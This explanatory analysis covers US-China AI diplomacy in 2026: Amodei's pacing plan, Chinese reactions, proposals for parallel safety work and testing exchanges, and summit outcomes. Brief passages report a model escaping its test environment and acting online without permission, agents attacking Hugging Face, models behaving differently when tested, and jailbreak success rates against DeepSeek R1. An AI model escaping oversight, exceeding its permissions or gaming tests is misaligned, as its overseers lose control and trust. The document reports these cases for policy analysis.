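Amodei argued that America's ability to slow down would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states, above all China. A country with a long lead can use some of that time for safety work and remain ahead, but a lead of a few weeks is too short for this. He therefore asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop smuggling. He also wanted a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

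In the game, the United States loses less by being careful alone when its lead is longer. But China has less reason to accept a deal that preserves that lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one.

The size of the lead is another difficulty. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies had a substantial advantage in computing power, but acknowledged that Chinese labs were "not far behind" in model intelligence. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticised the paper's assumptions as articles of faith.

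Beijing reacted within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". A foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, identified a real conflict in the plan, saying Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while also calling for restrictions to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

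The *Global Times*, a nationalistic Chinese state newspaper, also attacked the idea of a single winner. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quoted experts who rejected a "winner-takes-all lens" and argued that winning would not remove the risks both countries share. Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who said both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. The articles' argument also serves Beijing's interest in ending export controls.

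President Trump rejected a slowdown too. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

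### Rejection or scepticism?

Carnegie's writers doubted that Beijing had rejected pacing for good. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), published the day after the foreign ministry's statement, set out the practical obstacles to pacing. Carnegie's Anton Leicht said companies would first have to agree on what counted as "paced" development, such as a capability threshold or a limit on computing power. They would then need a way to check compliance, and government backing to stop any company from breaking the agreement. If even one major developer refused, the risk could remain almost as high as before. Singer added that the science of verification was still at an early stage.

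Singer thought China's reaction "probably reflects geopolitical dynamics rather than a permanent stance". He expected Beijing might reconsider if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In mid-November the party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival after an "intelligence explosion". According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article showed awareness of the risk but did not call for slowing down, so it only partly supports Singer's expectation.

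In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that official Chinese attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talked about China, and only lightly about pacing itself. They argue that if someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, the party will always respond to the attack. Much of the coverage in China's technology and business press was relatively factual. They found scepticism among technology and policy specialists, some of whom questioned Amodei's motives while others asked whether pacing was feasible.

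Earlier events partly support this reading. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but Chinese officials did not respond. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* had also found that Western essays on AI safety circulated freely in China without being systematically politicised. The comparison is imperfect, because by September the American debate was much louder and harder for Beijing to ignore. Beijing's response to a prominent pacing proposal that made no demands about chips would be a better test.

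The evidence for actual Chinese interest is weaker. Sheehan and Zhuang report that, in conversations, "some influential members" of the AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one response. They don't name these people, so readers can't tell how many there were or how influential they are. People willing to speak to Carnegie may also be unusually open to cooperation. Published opinion isn't a reliable check, because Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". Chinese experts who favoured pacing would have had good reason to say so only in private after two ministries condemned the essay.

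### Did strict rules hold China back?

How much a country loses by being cautious also depends on how much its rules slow it down. American technology companies have long argued that it loses a lot. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China. In May 2026, hours before the ceremony, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI testing and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. In June he signed a slimmer version, with voluntary government tests 30 days before a model's release instead of 90.

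Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, answered that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years of strict AI rules. He did not claim that the rules had helped. They slowed deployment at first, when some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. He thought capital, research talent and computing power mattered far more than regulation. He also credited China's practice of issuing narrow rules quickly and revising them often, which helped regulators learn about the technology and enforce the rules more reasonably.

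This refutes the claim that a country with strict rules must fall behind, but it doesn't show that the rules did little to slow Chinese companies. Nobody knows how fast those companies would have advanced without the rules, and if talent and computing power matter as much as Sheehan says, they could have hidden a substantial slowdown. Beijing had also softened its generative AI rules when it thought China was behind.

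His example is less useful for judging the drawbacks of pacing. China's content tests come before a model's public release, so a company can keep training a stronger model while it waits for approval. Amodei's proposal would limit how fast companies improve their models, which China's rules have never tried to do.

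## What US-China talks do the analysts propose, and what have talks achieved?

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, achieved very little. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the delegations. Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

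Beijing may have sent diplomats because it wanted to discuss chips. If so, its priorities would have to change before the problem could be solved, whereas better planning would be enough if it had simply picked the wrong people. Singer thinks Beijing's priorities have begun to change. He points to Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found similar to his company's. The tests show that Chinese researchers take the risks seriously, but they don't show what Chinese officials will ask for in a negotiation.

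In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle and included no way to verify compliance.

### AI safety in parallel

In a July 2026 proposal, Sheehan assumes that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. Sheehan instead proposes "AI safety in parallel," in which each country makes its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Most of the important decisions would therefore be domestic. Talks would aim to make both countries' systems safer, because a catastrophe caused by either country's AI could cross borders. They would also aim to let each government see what the other is doing about testing and safeguards, which could calm the race somewhat.

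Officials would exchange information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities in AI models, such as designing a new pathogen or evading a human operator's control. Unofficial Track II meetings could handle less sensitive subjects. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, while Chinese regulators have more practice in registering and testing models. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how China runs its system, though he doesn't want it to copy Chinese rules, many of which conflict with free speech.

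Sheehan considers trust between the two governments unrealistic and unnecessary. Discussion tends to show how well officials understand a risk, so the Americans could gain confidence in their Chinese counterparts' understanding, though not in their intentions. He admits that officials who understand a danger may still do nothing about it, so he would combine what the Americans learn from talks with an analysis of China's interests.

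Talks work only if the right people attend. A delegation like the one in Geneva could have seemed ignorant even if engineers in Beijing understood the risks well. A well-briefed official can also give too favorable an impression by describing tests that no company is required to run.

Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus partly because nobody yet knows what they should require. Even the leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful. He therefore thinks it is more important for both countries to get better at building AI safely than for them to do the same things.

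### Who could measure "25 percent safer"?

Some safety methods also make a model more capable, which is a drawback when the model belongs to a rival. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it.

Suppose that a Chinese model has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year and can complete half the tasks in a difficult test. Suppose also that the technique would cut the risk to 3 percent and raise the completion rate to 51 percent. Relative to the starting figures, the risk falls by 25 percent and capability rises by 2 percent. To compare these changes, let *s* be the benefit to the United States of each 1 percent of extra safety, and *h* the harm to it from each 1 percent of extra Chinese capability. Sharing makes sense when 25*s* is greater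 than 2*h*, which means *h* must be less than 12.5 times *s*. An official who believed that one country could win the race permanently might well put *h* higher than that.

Measuring the two percentages would be harder. On a test of 1,000 tasks, a model that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a gain of one point could easily be chance. Nobody can observe a 4 percent chance of disaster directly, so testers would have to measure something else, such as how often the model helps with a harmful request, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A technique can also prove more useful than its inventors expected. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI safer, and it helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted.

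Developers know their models best, but they have a commercial interest in the answer. The US government has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while CnAISDA, China's nearest counterpart, appears to have no research staff of its own. Many leading Chinese models are open, so American testers can download one, apply a technique and measure its effect before deciding whether to share the technique. Chinese testers can't do this with closed American models. If technical exchanges seem too risky, Sheehan would limit the talks to broader approaches to testing.

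### What to share and what to withhold

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, published in April 2026, Singer and Knight propose a rule that is easier to apply. The two countries would discuss how to look for dangers without revealing exactly what they find.

| | Discuss | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave; how to use AI models as testers; how to run laboratory studies safely | The specific tactics that work; ways of getting models to reveal sensitive data; dangerous biological or chemical knowledge |
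| Safeguards | Content filters, limits on what an AI agent may do, and usage restrictions | Methods that require access to a model's inner workings |

The laboratory studies would test whether AI gives people more practical help than published literature does. Researchers with different levels of experience would work in a secure facility, using harmless experiments in place of dangerous ones.

Singer's May article has a narrower agenda that starts with testing. He adds that the US government should prepare with frontier developers to avoid revealing trade secrets or national security information, but remember that these companies have their own interests. In the April article, Knight and Singer also suggest that the talks include experts who are close to government but outside it, such as members of CnAISDA. They think Britain's AI Security Institute could keep talking to both countries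 when relations are bad.

The analysts argue that Americans have a direct interest in better Chinese safeguards. In US government tests, one version of DeepSeek's R1 model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. When testers used common methods of getting around safeguards, it gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models.

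R1 is an open model, so anyone who runs their own copy can leave out an external content filter. This is a weakness in Knight and Singer's rule, because the safeguards they consider safe to discuss would be least effective for the models they are most worried about. Protections built into the model are harder to remove, but discussing them could reveal how developers build their systems.

The analysts cite gene editing as a precedent for cooperation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, tightened its rules and set up a national ethics committee. Many of its rules now match Western ones, "at least on paper". The case shows that foreign pressure can influence Chinese safety rules. But editing embryos offered China no obvious strategic advantage, whereas both governments think AI offers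 one.

### From Beijing to Washington

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to establish a government dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September, during trade talks in New York. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. The summary from China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), covered tariffs, a trade council and an investment council before mentioning AI in one sentence, with no details of what the two men discussed about it.

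Knight and Singer had instead asked for a narrow conversation protected from changes in the wider relationship. Bessent and He also negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt their discussions of AI. One advantage over Geneva is that both men are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly.

US officials announced plans for an AI incident line shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington that month, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note. The summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government then published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

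- The White House said the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026".
- China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "in November 2026".

The US and Chinese governments both said their dialogue would cover risks and benefits and that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

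Jeffrey Prescott, who writes for Carnegie's American Statecraft Program, sharply criticized the Trump-Xi summit in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026). He wrote that the two leaders "said and did little" of consequence while AI companies were reporting alarming failures. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after one escaped its test environment and acted on the internet without permission. He warned that people would remember the summit as "a fatal blunder" if a more harmful incident happened before governments restrained the technology.

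Prescott supports talks and thinks even an understanding along Sheehan's lines could reduce the risk, but he complains that Trump didn't want one. Two days before the state dinner, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. After meeting Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. A few days later, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

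### An alert line without a threshold

Prescott also doubted that the incident line amounted to much, saying it might only mean that Bessent and He would answer their phones in a crisis, which he compared to "keeping DMs open". He cited a report that China had not explicitly agreed to anything more formal. The State Council's statement shows that Beijing had at least accepted the idea, but it gives no details.

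In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. Sheehan and Singer had recommended something similar, though the speech doesn't show whether either of them influenced it.

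A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not say who would staff the alert line or what would happen after an alert. Without a clear threshold for alerts, it is hard to say whether OpenAI would have had to tell Washington about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, or whether Washington would then have had to tell Beijing. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how capable its companies' unreleased models were.

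Earlier hotlines between the two countries failed for political reasons more than technical ones. China cut off several military channels in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI hotline would be just as easy to ignore, and an AI incident could spread much faster than the balloon dispute.

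### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the official summary in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

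Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

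If both governments hold to that, they would extend the 2024 principle well beyond nuclear weapons. But the Chinese summary contains only Xi's general remark about human control and doesn't mention military operations. The claim of an agreement therefore depends on Bessent's account, which doesn't specify what counts as "major" or how much a person would have to do to be involved.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. It was still pending on 17 November, and neither the Chinese summary nor Bessent's interview mentioned a separate session or any exchange of testing methods. The leaders may have counted their own conversation as the next step in the dialogue, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

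### Should chips be part of the bargain?

Sheehan and Singer both reject "chips for safety", a deal in which the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer says Washington should refuse it in 2026 as it did in 2024, and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Sheehan argues that AI safety is a complex problem that keeps changing, so progress takes a genuine and sustained desire to solve it, and a government that did the work only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. He says "we should walk away" if chips are all that Chinese officials want to talk about.

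One practical reason to agree with him is that the United States could not easily take back chips it had delivered, while China could let its safety work lapse without anyone noticing. The argument is weaker for commitments that outsiders can check. A country could keep to a limit on computing power without caring about safety, as long as inspectors would catch it cheating.

Others think the controls decide whether talks can succeed, but disagree about whether they help or hurt. Amodei wants tighter controls to preserve the American lead, while Chinese critics of his plan see such controls as incompatible with cooperation. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories should keep their lead.

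On November 16th, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. Xi still called for more communication on AI, so the tighter controls did not end the dialogue. But he committed China to nothing specific, so it is unclear whether looser controls would have achieved more.

Easing the controls may also be worth less to Beijing than it was in 2024. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. That is an American official's interpretation, and Chinese companies might be much more interested in better chips or chipmaking equipment.

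### Aiming higher

MIRI and the supporters of pacing want the US and China to do more than exchange information. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, information alone would not change either government's choice, but an agreement with inspections and penalties might.

Sheehan replies that such agreements are probably impossible for now, and that starting with unrealistic goals could backfire. Events since July support his first point. Trump has rejected international control of AI, and on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said he would not allow strong regulations that tried to "control and suppress" it.

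That is also a problem for Sheehan's plan, AI safety in parallel, which depends on each government acting at home out of self-interest. A president who opposes regulation may not do his part. Through talks, Beijing could learn what American companies test for, but it could also learn how little the US government requires.

Sheehan concedes that, depending on how the technology develops, his approach "might well prove insufficient", and says the two countries would then have to "adapt quickly". He doesn't specify what would show that they needed to adapt. A binding agreement would need ways to verify compliance, and Singer has said that the science of verification is still at an early stage. If governments wait for parallel efforts to fail before developing those methods, they may not be able to adapt quickly enough.
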